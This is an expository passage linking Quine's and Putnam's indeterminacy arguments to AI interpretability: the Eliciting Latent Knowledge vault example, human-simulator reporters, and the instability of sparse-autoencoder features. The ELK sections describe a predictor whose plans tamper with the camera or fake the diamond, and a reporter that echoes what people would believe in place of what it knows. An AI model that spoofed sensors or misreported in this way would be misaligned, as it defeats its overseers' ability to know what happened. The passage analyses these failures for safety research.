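Each view so far assumes that one translation is correct and concerns how to find it. The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam doubted this assumption, arguing that many conflicting interpretations of a human language can fit all the evidence anyone could ever collect. AI safety researchers have found a similar problem, in which a network that learns to translate for people can get a perfect score in the wrong way.

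### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist among a people whose language no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. She tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on many occasions and noting when people agree. If they agree exactly when she would agree to "Rabbit?", her guess about the whole sentence is probably right. Quine accepted this as ordinary induction. He thought she could also identify words for "not", "and" and "or", since "not", for example, turns a sentence people accept into one they reject.

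The term "gavagai" inside the sentence may refer to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to parts of rabbits that are still attached. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a rabbit stage and some rabbit parts, so people would agree to the sentence on exactly the same occasions whichever the term refers to. Pointing doesn't settle the question, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part.

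The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but then she needs a translation of "is the same as". If she translates a local phrase that way, the answers suggest that gavagais are rabbits. The same answers fit rabbit stages if she instead translates the phrase as "is a stage of the same animal as". Changing the translation of the phrase makes up for changing the translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two translation manuals can fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other in countless places.

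Quine held that there is no fact of the matter about which translation manual is right, which is a stronger claim than that linguists may never find out. *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003), a dissertation, discusses the contrast he drew with physics. Evidence leaves theories of physics open too, but he held that there is still a fact of the matter in physics.

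Someone who translates between two networks can look inside them, which Quine's linguist could not do with her speakers. Quine considered a similar objection, in which a bilingual's nerves link each sentence to its translation. He answered that another bilingual could have different links and still use each language exactly as the first one does. Shared dictionaries of features may have a similar problem if another random seed gives different entries that work equally well.

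Quine gave no pair of complete rival translation manuals. He explained that producing one would take a second full translation project, without the usual hints from interpreters. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy is, in an interesting sense, a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high.

### Putnam's shuffle

Putnam's argument includes a method for building the rival interpretation. Suppose a language describes three objects: a diamond, the pedestal it rests on, and the camera that films it. Only the diamond is valuable. The method replaces the diamond with the pedestal, the pedestal with the camera, and the camera with the diamond throughout the interpretation.

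| Expression | Intended interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the pedestal |
| "the pedestal" | the pedestal | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "is valuable" | the diamond | the pedestal |
| "rests on" | (diamond, pedestal) | (pedestal, camera) |
| "films" | (camera, diamond) | (diamond, pedestal) |

"The diamond rests on the pedestal" was true because the pair (diamond, pedestal) was on the list for "rests on". Now "the diamond" refers to the pedestal and "the pedestal" refers to the camera. The sentence is still true because the pair (pedestal, camera) is on the new list. "The pedestal is valuable" was false and stays false because the camera is not on the new list for "is valuable". Every sentence keeps its truth value even though every name has a new referent.

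In general, let P be the shuffle, a one-to-one function from the objects to themselves. A name that referred to x now refers to P(x), and a predicate that applied to the members of a set X now applies to the members of P(X), the set of their replacements. The sentence that applies the predicate to the name is true under the new interpretation if P(x) is in P(X), which holds exactly when x is in X. Sentences with "not", "and", "every" or "some" keep their truth values too, since the shuffle only rearranges the same objects.

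Putnam extends this to other possible worlds in the *Appendix* (2012 online) to his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). For any interpretation under which at least one predicate applies to some objects but not all, in at least one possible world, there is a second interpretation that differs from the first but makes the same sentences true in every possible world. Putnam constructs it by choosing a suitable shuffle for each world separately. In one of his examples, "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every world, although "cat" refers to cherries in any world that has both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree.

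A sticky wall ruled out the mirror-image map of de Blanc's corridor, but it would not rule out this shuffle. The shuffle also changes what the predicates apply to, so "sticky" applies to whatever "wall" now refers to. A reasoner that checks an alignment for coherence would not detect the shuffle either, because its result depends only on which sentences can be true together.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues that unintended interpretations can satisfy everything people believe, including all of science, and everything they will ever measure, so these can't single out the intended interpretation. Adding what people would have measured in other circumstances doesn't help unless something has already fixed the interpretation of "would have". Putnam relies on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem from mathematical logic, but Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument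 needs only the simple fact that almost any world with enough objects in it makes a consistent theory true under some interpretation. Putnam gave up the idea that truth is a match between words and a world independent of them, but Lewis found that conclusion incredible and looked for the mistake in the argument.

### A reporter for the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. A trained network, the predictor, receives the video so far from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then choose action sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of those may look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering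 in some form, since otherwise it could hardly predict the resulting video. The problem is how to extract this information from the predictor.

One approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the answers for simple situations, where they are sure what happened. At least two kinds of reporter fit all of these answers.

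A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. For instance, if the predictor records what is at each position (x, y, z), the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the room. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude. The two agree whenever people are right. If people mislabel even one example, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

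Yoshua Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the same difficulty in statistical terms. Querying a model about a variable normally requires training it on examples of that variable, and nobody has examples for causes that aren't directly observed.

Better labels solve only part of the problem. Someone could tamper with the vault on purpose and label the result herself, since she knows what she did and an onlooker does not. A simulation of the onlooker would get such labels wrong, but a simulation of a more thorough person, who checks for every trick people could think of, would get them right. AI assistants could teach people new tricks, but the predictor may have learned something, for example about transistors, that no assistant can explain with reasonable effort. A plan that exploits it would still fool a simulation of the best-informed person.

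One critic described the training process in terms of logic. The people's answers are a set of sentences, the predictor's internal state supplies the objects, and training searches for any interpretation that makes the sentences true. This condition is easy to satisfy. Suppose the state consists of only 20 yes-or-no variables, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, and people have labelled 1,000 of them. Then 2 to the power of 1,047,576 different functions from states to answers agree with every label. For any unlabelled state, exactly half of these functions return "yes".

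Training does not choose at random among the interpretations that fit the data, and more labels eliminate most of the accidental fits, such as a function that reads "diamond" off the predictor's variables for eggs. But every consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, by Gödel's completeness theorem, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A reporter could therefore fit new labels by computing what people would answer and then constructing an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this answer true. Its translations would be faithful under that interpretation but useless. Corrections here come only from the people's side, whereas in ordinary machine translation paired phrases constrain both sides.

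### The real cat and the hacked camera

Christiano had earlier stated the difficulty formally. A person's world model has a set S of possible courses of events, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the video one would see for each. The AI's model has its own S′, P′ and O′, and the two models share a set of possible videos. The intended translation is a map c: S′ → S, which takes each element of S′ to the element of S that describes the same situation. It runs in the same direction as de Blanc's φ, so a person's goal U would become U∘c in the AI's model.

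The indirect map c\* takes a detour through the video:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

It first uses the AI's model to predict what the camera would show, then gives the probabilities a person would assign to the human states after seeing that video.

Suppose a room with a camera can be in one of three states. In REAL, a cat is in the room. In EMPTY, there is no cat and the camera works. In FAKE, there is no cat, but a hacked camera shows one. Before seeing the video, the person gives REAL a probability of 49.9%, EMPTY 50% and FAKE 0.1%. The AI's model has its own versions of these states, REAL′, EMPTY′ and FAKE′.

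| AI state | Video | c | c\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL′ | Cat | REAL | REAL 99.8%, FAKE 0.2% |
| EMPTY′ | No cat | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| FAKE′ | Cat | FAKE | REAL 99.8%, FAKE 0.2% |

The 99.8% is 49.9 divided by 50, the total probability of the two states that produce a cat video. In the first two rows, both maps lead to the same answer to "Is there a cat?" In the third, c leads to "no" and c\* to a confident "yes". If the goal is to have a cat in the room, then under c\* a hacked camera satisfies it exactly as well as a cat does, and a planner will choose whichever is easier to arrange.

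Generating footage from Bob's latent state for Alice to watch also fails here, because it is a case of c\*. If somebody can hack the camera, the footage does not determine whether there is a cat.

### No fact, or not enough evidence

Christiano and colleagues need only the claim that the available training signal does not settle a translation, which is much weaker than Quine's claim that no fact settles it. The cat is either in the room or not, and the AI's model has different states for the two cases. Christiano and colleagues believe that a correct reporter exists, and they restrict themselves to questions with unambiguous answers. Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

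The weaker claim is more troubling for goals. Suppose an agent's goal is to make the sentence "the diamond rests on the pedestal" true. Putnam's shuffle changes what every word in the sentence refers to, but the sentence stays true in exactly the same possible worlds, so an agent that ranks worlds by whether it is true would choose the same plans under both interpretations. The map c\*, however, does change truth values, because it turns "there is a cat" from false to true whenever somebody has hacked the camera.

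Quine allowed that two good translations of one sentence might differ in truth value, provided no experience would lead speakers to accept either. He had highly theoretical sentences in mind, such as "Neutrinos lack mass". A milder indeterminacy can arise with everyday words. Suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. The AI's model contains the bacteria, while the person's model contains only "sick" and "not sick". Christiano thought it unclear whether c should return "sick" or "not sick", and the choice could matter for a goal of keeping Alice healthy. In borderline cases like this one, there may be no fact about which translation is correct.

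### Causes and natural kinds

Philosophers usually reply to Putnam that causes determine what words refer to. "Neptune" refers to a certain planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and other speakers learned the name from them. Putnam answers that this account is just more theory. One can reinterpret "causes" along with the rest of the vocabulary so that the sentence "the diamond causes people to say 'diamond'" stays true even though "the diamond" refers to the pedestal.

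Lewis replies that this misunderstands the constraint. An interpretation has to respect causation itself, not just make our sentences about causation true. In the three-object example, the actual causal chain runs from the diamond to the word, so the shuffled interpretation is wrong no matter which sentences it makes true.

Lewis's distinction is easy to apply to a network, because an engineer doesn't have to define causation in the network's terms. She can remove the diamond and see which activations change. This test would expose a reporter that reads "diamond" off the variables for the pedestal. It is less useful for separating c from c\*. A cat in the room causes the camera to show a cat, so removing the cat changes both the activations that track the cat and those that track the picture. To tell them apart, the engineer has to hack the camera herself, and she can only use hacks she knows.

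Following a network's training history also leaves the interpretation open. One proposal is to interpret the network while it trains and trace each concept from its first appearance, when the network is still simple. If the next batch of data contains many cats, researchers would look for a new cat detector. But they would still have to determine whether it detects cats or pictures of cats.

Lewis himself preferred a different constraint. He held that most classes of things are arbitrary collections and only a few follow real similarities in nature. He proposed that the correct interpretation best balances making our theory true against giving its terms natural referents. Naturalness comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) describes the position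 as requiring that classes really exist and divide into natural and arbitrary ones.

This works well against the shuffle, because a class that contains cherries in some worlds and cats in others is hardly natural. But it does not help much with Quine's rabbits. Lewis concedes that rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts seem only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all. The hacked camera is a similar case, since "the camera shows a cat" also describes an ordinary class of situations.

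Training also needs a measurable proxy for naturalness. The conditions on natural latents are one candidate, but they can favour the wrong concept, such as the signal in the door sensors' shared cable instead of the state of the door.

### Simplicity

For a large enough predictor, a preference for simple reporters could select the human simulator over the direct translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, but its size depends only on that model. Although the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor, it may have to grow as the predictor does. For example, if the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, a translator that counts the people in a room has to recognise people in a cloud of atoms. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* similarly notes that a strong simplicity requirement may rule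 out the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues also tried other penalties and looked for a bad reporter that would escape each.

- Computation time. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to make its own. But if these inferences are fairly easy for a model of a person, their cost stays the same however large the predictor becomes, and the translator may end up slower.
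- Use of late variables. The simulator needs the finished video, so one could penalise reporters that read variables which the predictor computes late. A bad reporter could save time by returning "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will stay or people will believe that it stays. If a robber first fixes the camera and then steals the diamond, this reporter returns "yes" before the theft.
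- Working with many predictors. The simulator reads only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way, and one could penalise this. But a bad reporter could check whether it has the expected predictor and produce nonsense for all others.

*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, describes a disguised version of the bad reporter that avoids a related penalty. This version works only with the real predictor and is hard to adapt to other predictors, but it is still simpler than direct translation.

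These theoretical counterexamples show that each penalty can fail, but not that it would fail for a typical network. Christiano and colleagues consider their argument against penalising computation time much less decisive than their arguments against relying on better data, and say a clever choice of training examples might still give the translator a large enough advantage.

### Changes to the state

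Christiano's most interesting suggestion is to compare how the two maps treat nearby states. REAL′ is close to states where the cat sits a little further to the left, while FAKE′ is close to states where the hack is clumsier and anyone can see something is wrong. The intended map c sends nearby states to nearby states. The map c\* sends FAKE′ to a state with a real cat but sends its clumsier neighbour to a state with a hacked camera, and those two states are far apart.

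To make this exact, let t be a change described in words, such as "somebody disconnects the device that feeds the camera its picture". Let f′(t, s′) be the AI state that results from making this change in s′, and f(t, s) the human state that results from making it in s. The map should then satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Making the change t and then translating should give the same human state as translating first and then making the change. Mathematicians say the translation map commutes with the change. De Blanc's requirement that each model simulate the other is similar, with actions in place of t, and the theory of causal abstraction develops the idea further.

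With the hacked camera, disconnecting the device leaves an empty room and a working camera, so f′(t, FAKE′) = EMPTY′. The intended map passes the test:

c(f′(t, FAKE′)) = c(EMPTY′) = EMPTY, and f(t, c(FAKE′)) = f(t, FAKE) = EMPTY.

The indirect map fails this test. Disconnecting the device first and then translating gives c\*(EMPTY′) = EMPTY. Translating first gives REAL with a probability of 99.8%, and disconnecting the device then changes nothing, because in REAL there is a cat and no device. The two results differ, which exposes the error without anyone having to label FAKE′.

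But the test depends on the right f′, which describes changes inside the AI's model, where words like "disconnect" have no meaning yet. Suppose training produces an f′ that leaves FAKE′ unchanged. Then c\* gives REAL with 99.8% probability on both routes and passes the test to within 0.2 percentage points. The mistake in f′ makes up for the mistake in c\*, just as a changed translation of "is the same as" made up for reading "gavagai" as a rabbit stage. Putnam's point about "would have" applies here too. Christiano found the approach appealing but could not make it work, because it is hard to learn how changes act on the AI's states without using c\* to carry them over from the human model.

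The situation is better when the AI's model already accepts t as an input action, as the vault's predictor does. The model then computes f′ itself, and the shared action serves as an anchor. If disconnecting the device is one of the available actions, the predicted video will show an empty room where the person expected a cat, and c\* fails. But the person's own predictions about an unfamiliar action may also be wrong, and then even c fails the test. c\* also still gets a perfect score if none of the available actions would reveal the hack.

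## Whether learned models have discrete concepts to match

A correspondence needs a definite entity on each side, and the extraction view uses the entries of a learned dictionary as the network's entities. But two dictionaries of the same layer can differ in more than half of their entries. This could mean that the network has no discrete concepts, that it has them but the dictionaries miss some, or that several different lists of concepts describe the network equally well.

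One-to-one pairing is a sensible aim if each network has one correct list of concepts, and better tools should then bring it closer. If several lists are equally good, people have to choose among them even with perfect tools, and two people who choose differently will get different correspondences from the same pair of networks.

### Small and large dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a list of concepts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no concept on it splits into simpler ones). The researchers tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They mainly used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries.

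To test completeness, they added an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructed activations better, the entry had supplied missing information. If reconstruction got worse, the entry had duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary, so that information was counted twice. Entries whose highest cosine similarity with any entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 mostly improved reconstruction. The 1,536-entry dictionary had 657 such entries when compared with the 768-entry one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's error is 22% higher where the phrase occurs than elsewhere, compared with 13% higher for the larger one.

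Small dictionaries therefore leave things out, and large ones fail the test of atomicity. Researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, as if these were activations. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four parts, chosen from a list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein was split into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts resembled entries in small dictionaries. The decomposition is partial, since the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A language model given only descriptions of the parts still picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time.

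The sparsity penalty explains why large dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six directions at right angles. A dictionary with six entries represents a blue square with two of them, each with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries can give "blue square" its own direction, halfway between "blue" and "square". One entry with strength √2 then produces the same activation for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training a larger dictionary therefore tends to replace the six simple concepts with nine combinations, although the network has not changed. Matching "blue" then requires a complex correspondence with three entries: blue circle, blue square and blue triangle.

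The same arithmetic can remove hierarchies. Suppose the network represents any dog by a direction d, and a labrador by d plus a second direction at right angles to it. An ontologist would want one entry for "dog" and one for "labrador", both active for a labrador, at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary can instead contain "labrador", pointing halfway between the two directions, and "dog that is not a labrador". It still has two entries and reconstructs every dog exactly, but the penalty for a labrador falls to 1.41λ. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved a general version of this for the standard penalty: in an optimal dictionary, no entry is active only when another one is. He checked 14 million pairs of entries in an existing GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations on the kind of text it had been trained on, but he did find some on French and German text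 and on computer code.

When one concept is a kind of another, its entry is active only when the other's is. The missing hierarchies are therefore an effect of the training objective, and Dorrell stresses that they are not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies. He also shows that, given enough entries, an optimal dictionary exists with a separate entry for every data point, so splitting has no natural end. His proofs cover an idealised autoencoder with the standard penalty, so the many designs that keep only the k strongest entries may behave somewhat differently.

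### The same data with another seed

Researchers could agree on a dictionary size by convention, but it would make little sense to agree on a random seed. Paulo and Belrose found the 42% overlap in a small model, Pythia 160M. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, the overlap was only 30%. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched entries slowly. Even with nine dictionaries of the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each appeared in none of the others.

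Many of these orphans are understandable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The algorithm paired it with an entry for characters inside longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. So a single run misses some sensible concepts. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with the standard penalty also overlapped more between runs than those that keep the k strongest entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken for a full list of the features the model uses.

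Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which dictionary entries recur across training runs. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each entry in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than in the earlier study, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions.

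However, the average combines two distinct groups. Many entries came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and few were in between. Removing the stable entries did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next token than removing the unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries, to compensate for their being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Automatic descriptions of unstable entries mentioned substrings 39% of the time and phrases 4% of the time, compared with 11% and 32% for stable entries.

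The unstable entries occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Directions from one run's unstable group could be rebuilt almost as well from another run's group as from their own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on the others. The runs seem to find the same region but divide it into different directions. In an artificial test where the true features were known and lay in a low-dimensional region, the autoencoders likewise recovered the region but not the individual features. In GPT-2, though, the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, so finding the same region in every run is much less informative than finding the same concept.

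The lowest agreement comes from networks that solve physics equations. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained three networks on each of six problems, such as the spread of heat along a rod, then trained three dictionaries on each network. After the best one-to-one matching, entries from two dictionaries of the same network had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, and only 1.5% of the pairs exceeded 0.7. Random directions in a layer of this size would score about 0.25.

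Patil and colleagues also removed single entries from a network's hidden state and recorded where its solution changed. For the heat equation, 80% of the change fell within 17% of the domain. When they removed a principal component (a direction of greatest variance) instead, the same share of the change covered 70% of the domain. They report that this localisation was stable even though the entries were not, and infer that it is a property of the network rather than of any one dictionary. If so, it might be possible to match concepts by their effects on the solution even when their entries don't match.

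The paper's evidence for this is thin. It compares networks trained from different seeds, which does not show what happens when one network gets a new dictionary. It reports a spread below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but its results list spreads between 0.11 and 0.33. It also defines a negative difference from control entries as favourable and then counts positive differences as successes.

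The low agreement is less surprising than it looks, because between 77 and 141 entries were active at once in a layer of only 128 numbers. When more than 64 entries can be active in a layer this size, some activations always have a second decomposition with equally few entries, even with a fixed dictionary. The GPT-2 dictionaries used 64 active entries in a layer of 768 numbers, which leaves much less room for alternative decompositions.

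### Curved concepts

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one attribute, such as an age, a temperature, a colour or a day of the week. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces (manifolds), on which neighbouring points had similar meanings. Colours, for example, formed a bowl. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the positions in between affect what the model does.

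A dictionary can represent such a shape in more than one way. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Three entries at 120 degrees to each other can rebuild every point on the circle, with at most two of them active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a second dictionary that does this equally well. If all times are equally common, the average penalty is also the same, so training does not favor either dictionary. But no entry in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any entry in the other. By the usual cut-off of 0.7, every entry would be an orphan, although both dictionaries describe the same circle without error.

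The mismatch is harder to see when the dictionaries have more entries. Suppose one dictionary has 24 entries centred on the hours, and another has 24 centred on the half hours. Each entry has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a neighbour in the other dictionary. A matcher would report 24 excellent correspondences, even though the two entries in each pair are centred half an hour apart.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two good ways for a dictionary to represent a shape. In one, a few entries span the whole shape and are active for every point on it, like coordinates. In the other, many entries tile the shape, and each responds to a small part. Real dictionaries tended to mix the two, with redundant entries and uneven coverage. They suggest that this explains much of the instability between runs, since different seeds can lead to different but equally valid tilings. It could also explain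 why steering a model with a single entry often works badly, because a push in one fixed direction leaves the curve.

They could recover the shapes afterwards by looking for groups of entries that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely. Rare co-activation matters because two tiles from the same circle are hardly ever active together and may point in opposite directions, so a search for similar directions or correlated activity would not group them. On artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes. On this account, "time of day" is still a discrete item that can be listed and counted, but its values are continuous, and their division into hours in a dictionary comes partly from the autoencoder.

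Ontologies also represent continuous quantities. They usually record a temperature, for example, as a number attached to an individual instead of having a class for every temperature. Matching two such attributes takes a function, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, rather than a list of pairs.

### Dictionaries designed to be unique

Some researchers regard the instability as an engineering problem. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency between runs. With suitable design choices, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched entries on language-model activations. This shows that careful training helps, although the figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of entries that pass a strict test.

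However, two autoencoders can agree on directions and still disagree about which concepts are present in an input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, count an autoencoder as identifiable only if independent runs give nearly the same directions and nearly the same strengths for each input, apart from the order and sign of the entries. They prove that the first does not guarantee the second. For example, if a dictionary contains the directions east, north, northeast and southeast in a plane, a step to the east is one unit of "east", but it is also 0.71 units of "northeast" plus 0.71 of "southeast". Two encoders that share this dictionary could therefore represent the same step with different concepts.

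Their remedy adapts a condition from signal processing. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions and z a list of strengths. The condition is that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1, whenever the non-zero strengths in z belong to entries that are active in either of two inputs. To see why this helps, suppose two lists z and z′ gave the same activation. Then D(z − z′) would be zero, and the first inequality would make z − z′ zero as well, so the two lists would be the same. The compass dictionary breaks the condition because "east" minus 0.71 "northeast" minus 0.71 "southeast" is zero although the strengths are not. With low reconstruction error and enough variety in which entries occur together, Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs must nearly agree on both directions and strengths.

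They tested three changes to the standard design, adding them one at a time. The first allows negative strengths, so one entry can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the condition above. The third replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table gives the average cosine between matched directions and the overlap between the sets of active entries (the number in both sets divided by the number in either).

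| Design | Artificial data, directions | Artificial data, active entries | Pythia 160M, directions | Pythia 160M, active entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, k strongest entries | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also with the penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also with the better encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The artificial data came from a list of 4,096 discrete concepts, and the full design recovered that list almost perfectly. On Pythia it did slightly worse than the standard design. An overlap of 0.38 means two runs agreed on roughly 22 of the 40 active entries. Two runs of the best variant, with negative strengths alone, agreed on about 31. Results for the image model DINOv2 were similar, except that the variant with the penalty did best there.

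Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is optimisation, since the full design reconstructed Pythia's activations better than any other variant. Another explanation is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, do not come from a discrete list. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a method can be excellent at finding a discrete list where one exists and still fail to converge on one in a real network.

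Two other approaches avoid the question. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a more drastic method, which fine-tunes the network together with its dictionary and forces the directions towards right angles. Each activation then has only one decomposition. This gives a fixed list for the altered network, but any correspondence found with it may not hold for the original. For ordinary networks, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

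### Agreement hidden by superposition

Low similarity scores can also make two networks look more different than they are. Suppose two networks represent the same six independent features with three neurons each. The first network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The second's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. If all features have equal weight, even the best pairing of neurons gives correlations of only 0.5, because paired neurons share only one of their two features. The networks have identical concepts, so comparing those directly would give correlations of 1.

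Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether autoencoders can separate features that share neurons. They trained pairs of small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The paired networks arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network with a similarity above 0.5. Comparing the autoencoders' dictionary entries instead of neurons sharply raised the matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. With 32, where both networks had stored nearly all the features, the score came close to the maximum. With 8, it fell, possibly because the two networks had stored different features.

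Longon and colleagues then compared pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds. Dictionary entries matched better than neurons in both layers tested of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet50. When they instead used linear regression to predict one network from the other, using dictionary entries for both networks usually gave a lower score than using neurons for both. They suspect this is because the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

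These results support the extraction view in one respect, because they show that separate networks can share discrete features that their neurons do not reveal. But the clearest case is artificial. Nobody knows the true features for the image classifiers, and the researchers acknowledge that the autoencoders may have created some of the agreement by building new representations.

### When hidden variables can be recovered

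Another line of theory concerns when a network would learn the discrete variables that generated its data. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) cites a proof that observations alone can't determine continuous hidden variables. It is always possible to transform such variables into independent, normally distributed ones, rotate those by any angle, and transform them back. The resulting variables have exactly the same distribution as the originals and explain the observations equally well. This is the same problem as in the clock face example, but it affects every set of continuous hidden variables.

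However, networks favour some of these explanations over others, and Zhang and colleagues show that a preference for simple functions can rule out most of them. They treat all variables as strings of bits, each +1 or −1, and define a function's degree as the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one term. For a single task, computing the hidden variables first is never simpler than computing the answer directly. With many tasks it can be simpler, because the network computes the hidden variables once and reuses them for every task. With d hidden variables, a total reduction in degree of more than d² across the tasks is enough. For example, with ten hidden variables, 101 tasks that each become one degree simpler would suffice. Under further assumptions about the tasks, a learner that minimises total degree provably recovers the hidden variables.

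Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption. They show that comparing classes of observations can identify hidden concepts if the classes differ in enough ways. When only some classes meet this condition, the comparison still identifies some of the concepts.

These theorems give a reason to expect shared concepts in models trained on varied tasks, but they can't establish whether real networks have discrete concepts. Zhang and colleagues assume discrete variables, and nobody has shown that a trained language model minimises total degree. The theorems are also about whether a network represents the hidden variables, and even if it does, a dictionary could fail to find them.

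### What a correspondence can link

Networks appear to have at least some discrete concepts. Many of the dictionary entries that autoencoders found in GPT-2 came back in nearly all of 96 runs, and removing them damaged the model's predictions. This would be hard to explain if the activations had no definite structure for the autoencoders to find. The values of curved concepts, such as the hours on the clock face, are less likely to be discrete, because the network represents them continuously and any division comes from the dictionary.

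Current tools also miss concepts. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary had no entry for "make sure", and each run of an autoencoder leaves out entries that appear in other runs. But these omissions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because larger dictionaries split concepts further and match each other less, rather than settling on a common list.

The best explanation for much of the remaining disagreement is that several lists of concepts are equally good. Runs with different seeds divide the same region differently, reconstruct activations about equally well, and often produce entries that make sense. This evidence comes mostly from small models and one family of tools, so the proportions could change with other models or tools. A better criterion than sparse reconstruction might also favour one of the lists.

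If so, one-to-one correspondences are reasonable for the entries that recur. A simple check is to retrain both dictionaries with new seeds, match them again, and keep only the correspondences that reappear. Concepts that one dictionary has split need complex correspondences. For unstable entries, it is safest to match the regions they span, with a map from one region to the other. Eisenstat's theorem about condensations likewise guarantees agreement only between bundles of latents. The existing definition of a correspondence covers all these cases, because its entities can be formulas as well as named classes.

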